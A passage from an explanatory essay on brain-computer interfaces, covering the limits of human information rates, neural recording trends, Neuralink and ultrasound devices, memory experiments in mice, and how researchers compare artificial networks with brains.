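Input looks like a more promising target, since reading took four times as long as typing in the example. But the eye already sends the brain at least 10 million bits per second, and a reader uses about 20 of them. According to Xie and Alanwar, comprehension suffers when people read faster than about 28 to 45 bits per second. This fits Bostrom's argument that the bottleneck is making sense of the data, not delivering it. Input can still go somewhat faster, as Musk told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he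 plays recordings at one and a half to two times normal speed. Doubling the speed of input would be useful, but it would fall far short of the thousandfold gain he hopes for.

A stimulating implant faces another problem if it is meant to deliver skills as well as words. Jiang gives the example of copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another. The pattern would have to suit the second pianist's hands, muscles, sense of touch and way of correcting mistakes, but it developed through the first pianist's years of practice with a different body. Stimulation might speed up the second pianist's practice without replacing it. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write facts or abstract concepts directly.

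Thinking itself also appears to be slow. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated that cognitive control, the process of selecting what deserves conscious attention, has a capacity of only 3 to 4 bits per second. They varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long participants saw it, and measured how often participants responded correctly. The task was simple and artificial, so the estimate can't be converted into a speed for judging a report. But it fits other evidence that people handle one demanding task at a time. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that it is "a deep mystery" why people can't think a thousand thoughts in parallel.

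Many people feel that their minds are much richer than anything they can express, which Zheng and Meister call "the Musk illusion". A person could turn to any of about a thousand thoughts or actions in the next second, so all of them seem present at once, but they happen one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and say he might as well use a telephone. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could overcome this limit.

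They may be too confident. Their survey only covers measurements of what people do or say, so it cannot rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings that never reaches the muscles. Jiang, who is also sceptical of large gains, calls the size of any such stream an open empirical question. Researchers could investigate it by having people practise choosing among many options through an implant for a long time, then testing whether they exceed their best rates by hand or voice. So far, Neuralink's fastest users have only reached the range of speeds people achieve with an ordinary mouse.

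On present evidence, Musk is wrong to focus on bandwidth. Removing the limits on output and input would make the woman in the example only 1.6 times as fast, because she would still need ten minutes to judge the answer. More bandwidth also wouldn't bring her close to the machine's speed. An AI that communicates at a terabit per second is 100 billion times as fast as a person at 10 bits per second, and it would still be a million times as fast as her if she reached the megabit per second that Musk hopes for.

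### What more bandwidth could still add

The example understates what a faster connection would add to some kinds of work, because it treats the conversation as one request followed by one answer. In a fast exchange, the delay before each response can matter more than the number of bits sent. In a video game example from Paradromics, play is fluid with no added delay, clumsy at 200 milliseconds and unplayable at 500, although the player presses the same few buttons throughout. An implant might detect a movement while the brain is still preparing it, which would help a surgeon guiding a robot or a pilot flying a drone. For most work with a chatbot, saving a fraction of a second would hardly matter.

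An AI might also get information from a richer signal that its user did not set out to convey. Jiang lists attention, fatigue, emotion and the brain's response to errors among the signals that a high-capacity implant could pick up. An AI that detected its user's surprise at the third paragraph of a report could explain that paragraph without waiting for a question. The limit of 10 bits per second would not apply to these signals, because the person would not have to choose or formulate anything. This is a better argument for bandwidth than Musk's, because typing leaves this information out altogether.

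However, such signals don't always reveal what someone wants. A word may be active in the brain because the person is about to say it, has just read it, or has considered and rejected it. She may also prepare an action and then cancel it. If the AI acts on every signal, it will sometimes do things she had decided against, and if it asks her to confirm each one, the speed is again limited by how fast she can decide. The signals are therefore most useful where a wrong guess does little harm, such as giving an explanation she didn't want, and least useful where the AI would spend money or send a message in her name. Cameras, microphones and eye-trackers can also pick up some signs of surprise or fatigue without surgery.

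Musk's argument is most persuasive for thoughts that are hard to put into words. An architect may picture a staircase that would take pages to describe, and a colleague working from those pages would probably still draw something different. Putting a thought into words can also damage it. Xie and Alanwar describe experiments in which people saw a face on video and then tried to pick it out of a line-up. In a replication by 22 laboratories, people who described the face after a 20-minute delay were correct 16 percentage points less often than people who had not described it. When 31 laboratories asked for the description immediately after the video, the difference was only 4 points. Having to type out every request to a chatbot may do similar damage to ideas that began as images.

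Sketches, photographs, gestures and humming already convey some of what words leave out, and an AI that accepts them reduces the need for an implant. The mental picture may also be less complete than it seems. Zheng and Meister note that people believe they see a whole scene in sharp detail, although they see poorly a few degrees from where they are looking. The architect may likewise feel she can see the whole staircase before she has decided how many steps it has. In that case, an implant could not transmit the missing details, and she would have to work them out by drawing.

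Musk conceded that compressing an idea into a few words may be "a helpful thing to do", because it forces people to find what is essential. He expected people with faster connections to become more verbose, as programs became bloated once computers had plenty of memory. He still preferred having more memory, and an architect might well prefer an implant that could show a colleague her half-formed idea for a staircase. To build such an implant, engineers would have to recognise a thought in brain activity before the person had turned it into words or movement.

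## Does neuroscience know enough to connect thought to AI?

Neuroscientists know enough to turn some brain activity into movements and words. They can read other kinds of thought only roughly, and they don't know how to put a skill or a belief into anyone's head. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe human augmentation as "still in its infancy". Today's instruments reach too few neurons, and scientists don't understand what the neurons they already reach are doing. Researchers can measure how fast the instruments improve, but they have no similar measure for understanding.

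### How fast recording has grown

Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years for five decades. They compared this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, explains that they estimated a doubling time of 7.4 ± 0.4 years from the largest recordings of each era in a set of 56 studies. Stevenson and Kording predicted that physiologists would be able to record about 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years, and Musacchio judges that this has largely come true. Researchers now routinely record hundreds to thousands of neurons at once in animals.

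Newer estimates of the doubling time are mostly shorter. xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) reports that Stevenson had since shortened his estimate to six years. The blog post also fits two curves to a newer set of electrode recordings. One assumes a constant doubling time and gives 4.5 years. The other allows growth to speed up, which fits the data better and gives a doubling time of 3.6 years by 2021. Stevenson then redid the analysis with slightly different assumptions and got 4.5 to 5.6 years. However, the Stevenson Lab website that tracks new recordings still gives about seven years.

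Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes. If each one records a single neuron, the number of doublings needed to reach N neurons is:

doublings = log2(N / 1,024)

This gives 9.9 doublings for a million neurons and 26.3 for all 86 billion in a human brain. The time they would take depends heavily on the rate:

| Doubling time | Basis | Years to a million neurons | Years to 86 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
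| 7 years | Stevenson and Kording | 70 | 184 |
| 6 years | Stevenson's later estimate | 60 | 158 |
| 4.5 years | xcorr, constant growth | 45 | 118 |
| 3.6 years | xcorr, rate reached by 2021 | 36 | 95 |
| 2 years | xcorr, roughly the rate for optical methods | 20 | 53 |
| 1 year | Hypothetical | 10 | 26 |

One neuron per electrode is a generous assumption, since Musk said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that only about 400 electrodes were providing signals in Neuralink's second participant. Starting from 400 neurons would add nine or ten years at the seven-year doubling rate. But xcorr projects that growth will keep speeding up, with typical recordings reaching a million neurons by 2045.

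All these rates come from laboratory recordings, most of them in animals. Implants for people may lag behind the trend because they need to last for years, while a few weeks can be enough for a research probe in a mouse. But commercial investment could make implants improve faster than academic equipment did. The neuron count also doesn't measure how long or how clearly a device records each neuron.

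The largest recordings use calcium imaging rather than electrodes. Researchers make neurons produce a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell, then film the glow through a microscope. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), this method now covers about a million neurons in the mouse cortex, roughly 1 percent of the animal's brain. But it often takes only 1 to 30 images a second, so it misses many individual spikes, and researchers usually have to hold the animal's head still. Using it in people would require gene transfer and a way to get light in and out of the brain.

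Zanichelli and colleagues also compared methods by multiplying the number of neurons each one records by how often it samples them. By this measure, recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling about every two and a half years. But nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with enough detail to follow single cells. The closest attempts cover about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a tiny worm's nervous system.

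### Why an implant may not need every neuron

A decoder doesn't have to record every neuron. The activity of neurons that take part in the same task tends to rise and fall together, so recording some of them shows much of what the others are doing. Musacchio describes recordings from the spinal cords of walking animals in which three combined signals accounted for more than 80 percent of the variation in firing rates. The man in Card and colleagues' speech studies used a vocabulary of 125,000 words with just 256 electrodes.

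Recording more neurons also brings diminishing returns. Stevenson and Kording tested models that predict one neuron's spikes partly from the activity of the others. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons recorded, so going from 100 neurons to 1,000 helped about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000 would. They expected accuracy to level off once a recording included most of the cells that influence the predicted neuron.

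Precision Neuroscience takes this reasoning further. In October 2026 the company released a preprint describing an atlas of the human nervous system, which it calls functionally rather than anatomically complete. Nexithon Technologies' *Precision's Brain Atlas* (2026) reports that the atlas combines more than 180 hours of recordings from 70 surgical patients, at more than 100,000 locations. The patients' fingers were represented in the same order in the cortex. Neighbouring representations were about 0.8 to 2 millimetres apart, wider than the 0.4 millimetres between the company's electrodes. Precision's co-founder Benjamin Rapoport therefore argues that a whole-brain interface is more a "data milestone" than a matter of hardware.

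That argument suits a company whose electrodes lie on the brain's surface and record groups of cells. No patient had electrodes in all those places at once, so an atlas assembled from 70 people cannot show how distant regions of one brain work together on a thought. The patients also had tumours, epilepsy or other conditions that required surgery. The atlas is stronger evidence that engineers can learn where to put electrodes than that detailed recordings are unnecessary.

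Easy tasks may make sampling look more powerful than it is. Walking is repetitive, so a few signals may describe it well, but telling two similar abstract ideas apart could take many more neurons. Sampling helps much less with writing to the brain than with reading from it. A pollster can predict how a town will vote by asking 1,000 people but can't usually change the result by persuading only them. Similarly, a device that alters a memory may have to reach the particular cells that store it.

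### Heat, displaced tissue and surgery

Zanichelli and colleagues warn that physical limits may eventually cap the number of neurons anyone can record at once. Heat is one of these limits. A spike produces a signal of perhaps a ten-thousandth of a volt at the electrode, so the implant has to amplify it, turn it into numbers and transmit them. This uses power, which ends up as heat in or near the brain, and a rise of a couple of degrees can harm tissue. If each electrode needed 10 microwatts, an implant with 1,024 electrodes would give off about a hundredth of a watt. A million electrodes would give off 10 watts, half of what the human brain uses, and 86 billion would give off 860 kilowatts. Engineers can lower the power per electrode, for example by transmitting only the times of spikes, but implants with this many electrodes would require an enormous reduction.

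Electrodes inside the brain also take up space. The N1 has 64 threads with 16 electrodes each. If each thread is 5 micrometres thick and 50 wide and extends 5 millimetres into the brain, all 64 would displace less than a tenth of a cubic millimetre. A million electrodes of the same design would need 62,500 threads and displace about 78 cubic millimetres, the volume of a small pea. An implant with 86 billion electrodes would displace 6.7 litres, about five times the volume of the brain. Thinner threads with more electrodes on each would reduce this volume, but every thread can still damage blood vessels and provoke scarring.

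Surgery is another limit. If a robot placed one thread every ten seconds, it would place all of an N1's threads in 11 minutes but need more than a week for 62,500. Several robots could share the work, though reaching many regions would probably require more openings in the skull. Surgeons are finding gentler methods for today's devices. ALS News Today's *Neuralink tests brain implant approach that leaves protective layer intact* describes a Canadian participant who moved a cursor within an hour of an operation that left this layer, the dura, in place. Leaving it intact may make the operation safer, but it doesn't solve the problems of heat and volume.

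These calculations rule out reaching every neuron by making today's implant bigger, but they don't rule out an implant with a million well-placed electrodes, which might be enough for many purposes.

### Ultrasound and the flow of blood

Some companies hope to avoid implants by measuring blood flow instead of spikes. Active neurons need more oxygen and sugar, so nearby vessels widen and bring them more blood. A functional ultrasound device sends high-frequency sound into the head and picks up the echoes from moving red blood cells. As Infobae explains, the echoes show the speed and direction of the flow, and a computer can use this to estimate where neurons have become more active.

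Sam Altman's Merge Labs and a smaller rival, Bridge Neurotech, are both working on this method. Both grew out of Forest Neurotech, a non-profit laboratory whose researchers used ultrasound to detect hearing-related signals in people with brain injuries. Bridge announced $13.5 million in funding in October 2026, about a twentieth of what Merge has raised. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, Bridge is enrolling healthy adults in its first human study, which will measure their brain activity during simple tasks. The study will also include people who have had part of their skull replaced with certain artificial materials, some of which let ultrasound through more easily than bone.

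Blood flow takes about a second to respond to brain activity and several seconds to peak. By then, a person talking normally has made dozens of speech sounds. Better sensors would not remove this delay, because it comes from the body. Ultrasound is therefore poorly suited to tracking the rapid movements of speech or a hand.

Ultrasound may still suit thoughts that last longer. In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas used functional MRI, which also measures changes in blood, to reconstruct the gist of stories that people heard or silently told themselves. The decoder used a language model to propose wordings, then compared the brain response predicted for each with the one measured. It often captured the meaning but got the words wrong. Each participant first spent about 16 hours in the scanner, which weighs several tonnes. A wearable ultrasound device that did the same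 would be a great advance, but neither Merge nor Bridge has yet shown that its signals from outside the skull are good enough to turn thoughts into actions.

### Why reading needs less theory than writing

A decoder needs only examples of brain activity paired with the right answer, not a theory of the brain. ALS News Today's *ALS Nexus 2026* (2026) describes a test of Precision's electrodes in which a joystick supplied these examples. After about 20 minutes of training, three patients could move a cursor with their brain signals.

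Nobody has such examples for beliefs. Suppose engineers want a woman to know that a museum is closed on Mondays. She has to connect the fact with her existing ideas of that museum and of Mondays, remember it while planning a trip, and give it up if she later sees the museum open on a Monday. Learning it in the ordinary way presumably changes many connections in the brain. The engineers would have to know which connections to change in hers, and how to do so without damaging other memories that depend on the same cells. Yudkowsky and Soares call this unknown code the "data format" of thought.

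A skill may be even harder because it depends on the body that practised it, as piano playing does in Jiang's example. People also often can't explain what they know, so engineers have no list of instructions to translate into neural changes.

Mistakes in writing to the brain also have different consequences from mistakes in reading it. If a decoder moves a cursor the wrong way, the user sees the error and corrects it, and the correction can improve the decoder. If a device writes a false belief, the user may not notice, because the device has changed the mind that would have to detect the error.

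An implant could avoid this problem by sending the woman a sentence through her visual cortex and letting her learn from it as usual. That would require much less theory, but the implant would then be a substitute for a screen.

### Complete data on a microprocessor

Even if neuroscientists could record everything in a brain, they might not understand it. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They studied a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors. They treated the chip as a brain and three video games it could run (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviour. They knew every connection and could record every transistor, so they had better data than anyone has about any animal.

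Jonas and Kording then applied the standard methods of neuroscience. To imitate studies of brain damage, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked which games would still start. Some transistors were essential to only one game. Each of these performs only a simple operation that the other games happened not to need, so it would be a mistake to call one the "Donkey Kong transistor". They also looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the picture, and for rhythms like those in brain recordings. They found many patterns, but the methods did not reveal how the chip fetches instructions, stores numbers and does arithmetic.

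The comparison with a microprocessor may be unfair to neuroscience. Engineers designed the chip to be exact, with few spare parts, whereas a brain can lose many cells and keep working. Neuroscientists also combine their methods with knowledge of evolution, anatomy and behaviour, which Jonas and Kording deliberately set aside. The test shows only that plentiful data and standard analysis can fail to explain a much simpler machine, not that brains are beyond understanding. This matters little for decoders. A program could learn to read a game's score from the transistors even if nobody understood the chip, but adding a new level would require knowing how the game's code works.

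Kording had already argued in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* (2011) that advances in molecular biology might shift the bottleneck in neuroscience from obtaining data to interpreting it. A later review, *From Neurons to Cognition*, credited new instruments with major advances but concluded that scientists were "only beginning to comprehend" how the brain encodes and processes information.

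### Wiring maps of worms, flies and mice

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons in its most common sex. John White and colleagues published a map of its wiring in 1986, and Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten complete maps of individual worms since then. Computer models that combine the wiring with a simulated body now reproduce specific behaviours such as crawling. But after 40 years, nobody has a model that reproduces everything the worm does, including learning.

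A wiring map shows which neurons connect but not how strongly each one affects the next. It also leaves out most of the chemicals that spread between neurons and change how whole circuits behave. The same wiring can therefore produce different behaviour in a hungry worm and a well-fed one. Researchers can estimate some of the missing values from recordings, but several sets of values may fit the same recordings equally well. To choose between them, researchers have to switch particular neurons on or off and measure how the others respond.

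Maps of larger brains have improved quickly. Researchers now have complete maps of adult fruit fly brains, each with well over 100,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models based on the fly's wiring have correctly predicted how some circuits for feeding and grooming respond. This is evidence that structure can reveal function, at least for behaviours that a stimulus triggers fairly directly.

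The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, and that volume is about 0.2 percent of the brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. A map of a similar volume of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons, but people had fully checked only 104 of them. The cost of mapping has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. The images would take up at least 2 zettabytes, enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives.

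Even a cheap map would be of limited use to someone who wanted an implant, because researchers have to remove the brain to map it, and they usually cut it into extremely thin slices. Maps of other people's brains could teach researchers general rules, but the implant user's memories depend on details of their own wiring.

### Writing memories in mice

Scientists have already written simple memories into mice without a complete theory of the brain. In 2013 Steve Ramirez and colleagues at MIT put mice in a box and used a genetic method to label the hippocampal neurons that were active in that box and make them sensitive to light. The next day, they moved the mice to a different box and gave them mild electric shocks while shining light on the labelled neurons. When the mice returned to the original box, they froze in fear, although they had never been shocked there.

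The researchers only had to reactivate, at the right time, a representation of the box that the mouse's brain had already formed. They didn't have to know how the brain encodes it. This method is more powerful than strengthening a memory as it forms, which the human experiments with hippocampal implants attempted. But the mice had already visited both boxes, so the new memory only joined two experiences they already had.

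Gisella Vetere and colleagues went further in 2019 by artificially creating both halves of a memory in mice, the odour and the reward or aversion associated with it. They used light to activate the nerve endings that normally respond to one odour while stimulating brain pathways involved in reward or aversion. The mice had never smelled the real odour in training, but they later approached or avoided it depending on which pathway the researchers had stimulated.

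Vetere's experiment depended on unusually good knowledge of the mouse's sense of smell. Each type of smell receptor sends its signals to a small, predictable place in the brain, so the researchers knew where to stimulate. Nobody knows of a similar place for the rules of French grammar. Both experiments also relied on genetic modification and light delivered into the head, and both produced very simple associations (a place is dangerous, or a smell is good). They show that researchers can write a memory without understanding the brain as a whole. Writing a useful body of knowledge would require changing many memories precisely and making them fit together.

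### Neural codes that drift

Any interface must also cope with changes in the brain signals it records. Scarring and shifting electrodes cause some of these changes, but others come from the brain itself. In a study published in 2021, Carl Schoonover and colleagues recorded mice's neural responses to the same odours over several weeks. Individual neurons stopped responding to some odours and began responding to others, even though the mice's behaviour gave no sign that the odours had become unfamiliar. A program trained on the first day's brain activity to identify the odours did little better than chance after about a month.

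Neuroscientists call this representational drift, and they disagree about its cause. It may be a side effect of continual learning, or a way for the brain to mark when things happened. It also varies between brain regions. In the motor cortex, studies of monkeys have found that patterns shared by many neurons can stay stable for years while the recorded neurons change, so a decoder based on these patterns may last much longer than one based on particular cells.

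Engineers can correct for drift in brain recordings by asking the user to repeat a known task. Neuralink's participants used to spend an average of 55 minutes a week on this, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). In October 2026 the company said it had trained neural networks on recordings from its participants, who had used their implants for more than 50,000 hours. The networks were self-supervised, so they learned recurring patterns in the signals without labels for what the person was trying to do. They convert shifting brain activity into a steadier signal for the decoder. Some users could then calibrate for about ten minutes a week instead of ten minutes a day, and some decoders worked well for more than three weeks. In one experiment, a participant used a decoder calibrated about 20 months earlier.

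Speech decoders can adapt too. *FETTUCCINE* (Pandarinath, 2026) describes a system that runs on a mobile device and got as few as 4.39 percent of words wrong on recordings from one implant user. With further training on new recordings, it remained usable on later days. These results suggest that drift is manageable for devices that control a cursor or produce speech.

Drift is likely to be more troublesome for writing to the brain than for reading from it. A pattern of stimulation that made a mouse think of one odour in January might make it think of something else in February. A user can recalibrate a decoder by moving a cursor to a known target, but there is no equally simple test of whether a stimulator still produces the right abstract idea. The brain might learn to interpret a fixed pattern of stimulation, much as people learn to use a cochlear implant, so engineers would not have to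 track every change. But that learning takes practice, and an implant for instant knowledge would have to work without it.

### Models that predict new responses

The best reply to the objection that neuroscience knows too little is that engineers don't need to work out the brain's code if an artificial neural network can learn it from recordings. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Eric Wang and colleagues trained a network on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching natural videos. It then predicted how neurons would respond to kinds of images that weren't in its training data, such as moving dots and noise patterns. With only a little extra data from a new mouse, it could predict that mouse's neural responses too.

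Such models can also guide attempts to control brain activity. In 2019 Edgar Walker and colleagues used a network to design images that should strongly excite chosen neurons in a mouse. The neurons responded more strongly to those images than to natural pictures or to the patterns that should have worked best according to textbook theories. The method worked even though scientists had no simple description of what excites these neurons most. An implant could in principle search in a similar way for the pulses of current that would produce a desired pattern of activity.

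This approach weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because it might let engineers write to the brain before anyone can explain its data format. But it works best where researchers can define the result they want and measure it quickly. Walker's team wanted a neuron to fire more, and could check within seconds whether it had. To teach a person economics, engineers would need to know which pattern of activity counts as understanding economics, and a model that predicts neural activity doesn't identify that pattern.

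Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate a related limit with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make up an answer. The diary contains too little information to determine what was in the writer's brain. Neural recordings are much richer than a diary, but they still cover a small sample of neurons for a small part of a life, so a model trained on them may also fail when the person thinks about something new.

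### Moving a decoder from one person to another

Neuralink's October announcement offers some evidence that different brains encode intentions in partly similar ways, so engineers may not have to start again with each patient. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that the company took a network trained on one participant, P9, and adapted it to another, P2, while keeping 99 percent of its weights unchanged. The adapted network decoded P2's intentions better than P2's existing system, so most of what it had learned from P9 was also useful for P2.

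One percent of a large network can still do a lot, though. In a network with 10 million weights, 1 percent is 100,000 adjustable weights, compared with about 200 in the simple cursor decoder described at the beginning. The adjustable weights might learn how P2's electrodes correspond to P9's, which would differ for every pair of people. The frozen weights might contain something general about how brains plan movements, or they might mostly filter out noise, which would be useful in any brain. A comparison with a network that had the same share of its weights frozen but had never learned from a brain would help to tell these explanations apart.

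The result also comes from one pair of participants in the company's own report. According to Chip.pl, models trained on data from several participants have not yet improved live control. Neuralink wants to build what it calls an API for the motor cortex, a shared layer of software that could interpret any user's intended movements. A new user still has to train a decoder.

*A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding* describes a network trained first on neural recordings from more than one species and then adapted to human speech. The first stage of training helped it decode both attempted and imagined sentences. Recordings from other species could not have taught it English words, so it must have learned something more general from them, perhaps how populations of neurons behave over time.

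These transfers all involve movement or speech, where people have much in common. Human hands have the same joints, the brain areas for the fingers were in the same order in Precision's patients, and two people who say "water" make nearly the same sounds. People's memories and beliefs differ far more. Training a network to recognize hand movements in P9's brain activity would help it recognize them in P2's, but P9's data would contain nothing about the house where P2 grew up.

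## Do artificial networks come to represent the world as brains do?

Artificial networks and brains sort the world in broadly similar ways. Pictures of two animals tend to produce similar activity in a person's visual cortex, and the same is true in a network that has learned to recognise objects. The likeness is much weaker when researchers compare the detailed arrangement of the responses. Researchers also disagree about whether networks become more like brains as the networks improve.

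Researchers disagree partly because they measure the likeness between brains and networks in different ways. They present both systems with the same stimuli, such as photographs or sentences, and compare the resulting patterns of activity rather than individual units, because a particular neuron has no counterpart in the network.

### Three ways to compare a brain with a network

The most common method is linear prediction. Researchers record a person's brain activity in response to a set of stimuli, usually with functional MRI (fMRI), and feed the same stimuli to a network. They then fit a weighted sum of the network units' activity, like the one in the simple cursor decoder, to predict the activity at each point in the brain. Finally, they test the prediction on stimuli not used in the fitting. The correlation between the predicted and measured activity is called the "brain score". *Brain-Language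 Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 recent fMRI studies of language models, 22 of which used this approach. The method's flexibility is a weakness, because a network with thousands of units gives researchers thousands of weights to adjust for each point in the brain. They may therefore predict brain activity well even from a network that arranges the stimuli quite differently from the brain.

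In representational similarity analysis, researchers instead measure how much the brain's responses to each pair of stimuli differ, do the same for the network, and correlate the two lists of distances. A related measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities among all the stimuli at once and gives a score between 0 and 1.

The remaining method ignores distances and looks only at neighbours. For each stimulus, researchers find the k others that produce the most similar responses in the brain, find the k that do so in the network, and count how many are on both lists:

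shared neighbours = average over all stimuli of (number on both lists) / k

The score is 1 if every stimulus has the same neighbours in both systems and 0 if none has any in common.

A toy case shows how these measures can conflict. Suppose that a person and two networks respond to four pictures, and that each response is a single number:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 0 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
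| Network A | 4 | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Network B | 0 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

In both the brain and network A, the cat and the dog are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the car and the lorry. With k = 1, network A therefore gets a perfect score for shared neighbours. But many of its distances differ from the brain's. The cat and the lorry are 13 apart in the brain and 5 apart in network A, while the dog and the car are 5 apart in the brain and 13 in network A. Over all six pairs, the correlation between the brain's distances and the network's is close to zero.

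The distances between the pictures are nearly the same in network B as in the brain. But in network B the dog is slightly closer to the car than to the cat, and the car is slightly closer to the dog than to the lorry, so only two of the four pictures have the same nearest neighbour as in the brain.

| Measure | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction (correlation on the same four pictures) | 0.67 | 0.996 |
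| Correlation of distances | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Network A is more like the brain than network B is when measured by shared neighbours, but less like it by the other two measures. The claim that networks are becoming more like brains is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies the measure.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the boldest claim of convergence. It proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when developers train them on different kinds of data for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph of a street and a written description of it are like two shadows of the same scene. According to the hypothesis, a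 network that learns enough from photographs and another that learns enough from text will both come to represent the world that the photographs and text depict.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the models that could solve more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. They then compared vision models with language models using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they checked whether its neighbours in the vision model (the pictures with the most similar representations) matched its caption's neighbours in the language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours matched.

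They suggest three causes. The first is task generality. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs could rely on ear shape, but one that also has to name breeds, judge distances and describe whole scenes has far fewer workable options, so training networks on more tasks should push them towards the same few solutions. The second is capacity. If a best representation exists, a large network is more likely to be able to express it, while small networks are limited to different approximations. The third is a bias towards simplicity. Deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and López-Cardona and colleagues explain that greater scale strengthens this tendency, which leaves fewer possible representations.

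Huh and colleagues extend the argument to brains, which also have to extract the structure of the world from sights and sounds. They support this with earlier studies rather than brain recordings of their own. They also acknowledge that systems with different senses may never have identical representations. Touch, for example, can reveal an object's shape but not its colour.

The argument extends to brains only if brains are also close to the representation that networks are approaching. Evolution selected brains that helped animals survive on limited energy. An accurate model of the world often helps with that, but a partial model that uses less energy may help more. Networks could therefore converge with one another while moving away from brains.

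### Do better models match the brain more closely?

The broadest test to support convergence with brains is *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). It compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with fMRI recordings of people looking at thousands of photographs. The vision models processed the photographs, and the language models processed human-written captions of them. The researchers used CKA to compare the models' layers with different brain regions.

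Better models matched the brain more closely. The correlation between test performance and similarity to the brain was 0.89 among language models and 0.53 among vision models, where differences in accuracy accounted for only about 28 percent of the variation in similarity. The study includes 60 million measurements, but most come from comparing many layers with many brain regions. The correlation for language is based on 36 models, several of which belong to the same families, so they are not really independent.

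Shen and colleagues also followed some models through training and found that their similarity to the brain rose before their performance did. They suggest that models may need to develop brain-like representations to become more capable. The timing alone cannot establish this, because a model may learn much about language before it can answer any exam questions correctly. A stronger test would be to prevent a network from developing brain-like representations and see whether its performance suffered.

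Recordings from individual neurons give less support to convergence. In 2023 Drew Linsley and colleagues tested how well artificial networks predict the responses of neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a brain region that helps to recognise objects. Earlier research had found that the predictions improved as networks became more accurate on ImageNet, a standard test of naming objects in photographs. Linsley's team found that newer networks, though more accurate on ImageNet, predicted the neurons' responses less well. These networks had come to rely on different visual features from those the neurons responded to.

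Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf reported in 2024 on tests of more than 600 vision models of different sizes. As the models grew, their behaviour became steadily more like that of primates, but their match to neural activity levelled off. This suggests that a network's answers can become more human-like without its internal activity becoming more like the brain's.

These results conflict with Shen and colleagues' finding that similarity to the brain keeps rising even as models approach the top score on a test. The difference may come from the measure, since CKA and linear prediction can rank the same networks differently. It may also come from the recordings. Each point in an fMRI scan averages the activity of many neurons, so two systems could look alike at that scale even if their individual units respond to different things.

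For language, part of the apparent match comes from how researchers divided their data. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues showed this in 2024 by reanalysing recordings from an influential earlier study. fMRI signals change slowly, so sentences read one after the other produce similar scans whatever they mean. If researchers assign sentences at random to fitting and testing, most test sentences will have close neighbours in the fitting data. A feature that encoded only the sentences' closeness in time predicted the scans better than the language models did.

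The team then kept neighbouring sentences together, which removed this shortcut. Even untrained networks had previously achieved surprisingly high brain scores, which some researchers had taken as a sign that the design of language models is inherently brain-like. In the main fMRI data set, sentence length and position in the passage explained everything that these networks had predicted. Trained models did better, but most of their success came from the same two features and the basic meanings of individual words. Their use of context, which makes modern language models so capable, added only a little.

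The number of units in a network can also distort comparisons with the brain. According to López-Cardona and colleagues, one study in their review corrected for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design, and the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. Another study found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter, matched the brain about as well as models trained on billions, although the extra text made the models better at predicting words.

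Other studies in the review do favour convergence. One found that brain scores rise with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in size raises them by roughly the same amount. Another found that the match to language regions persisted after researchers controlled for information about individual words and for how well the models predicted the next word. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence overall supports the Platonic hypothesis. It more securely supports the weaker claim that language models and brains share some information about meaning. If the benefit of scale depends on how researchers control for network size, it is poor evidence that the two are heading for the same endpoint.

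### How large networks inflate the scores

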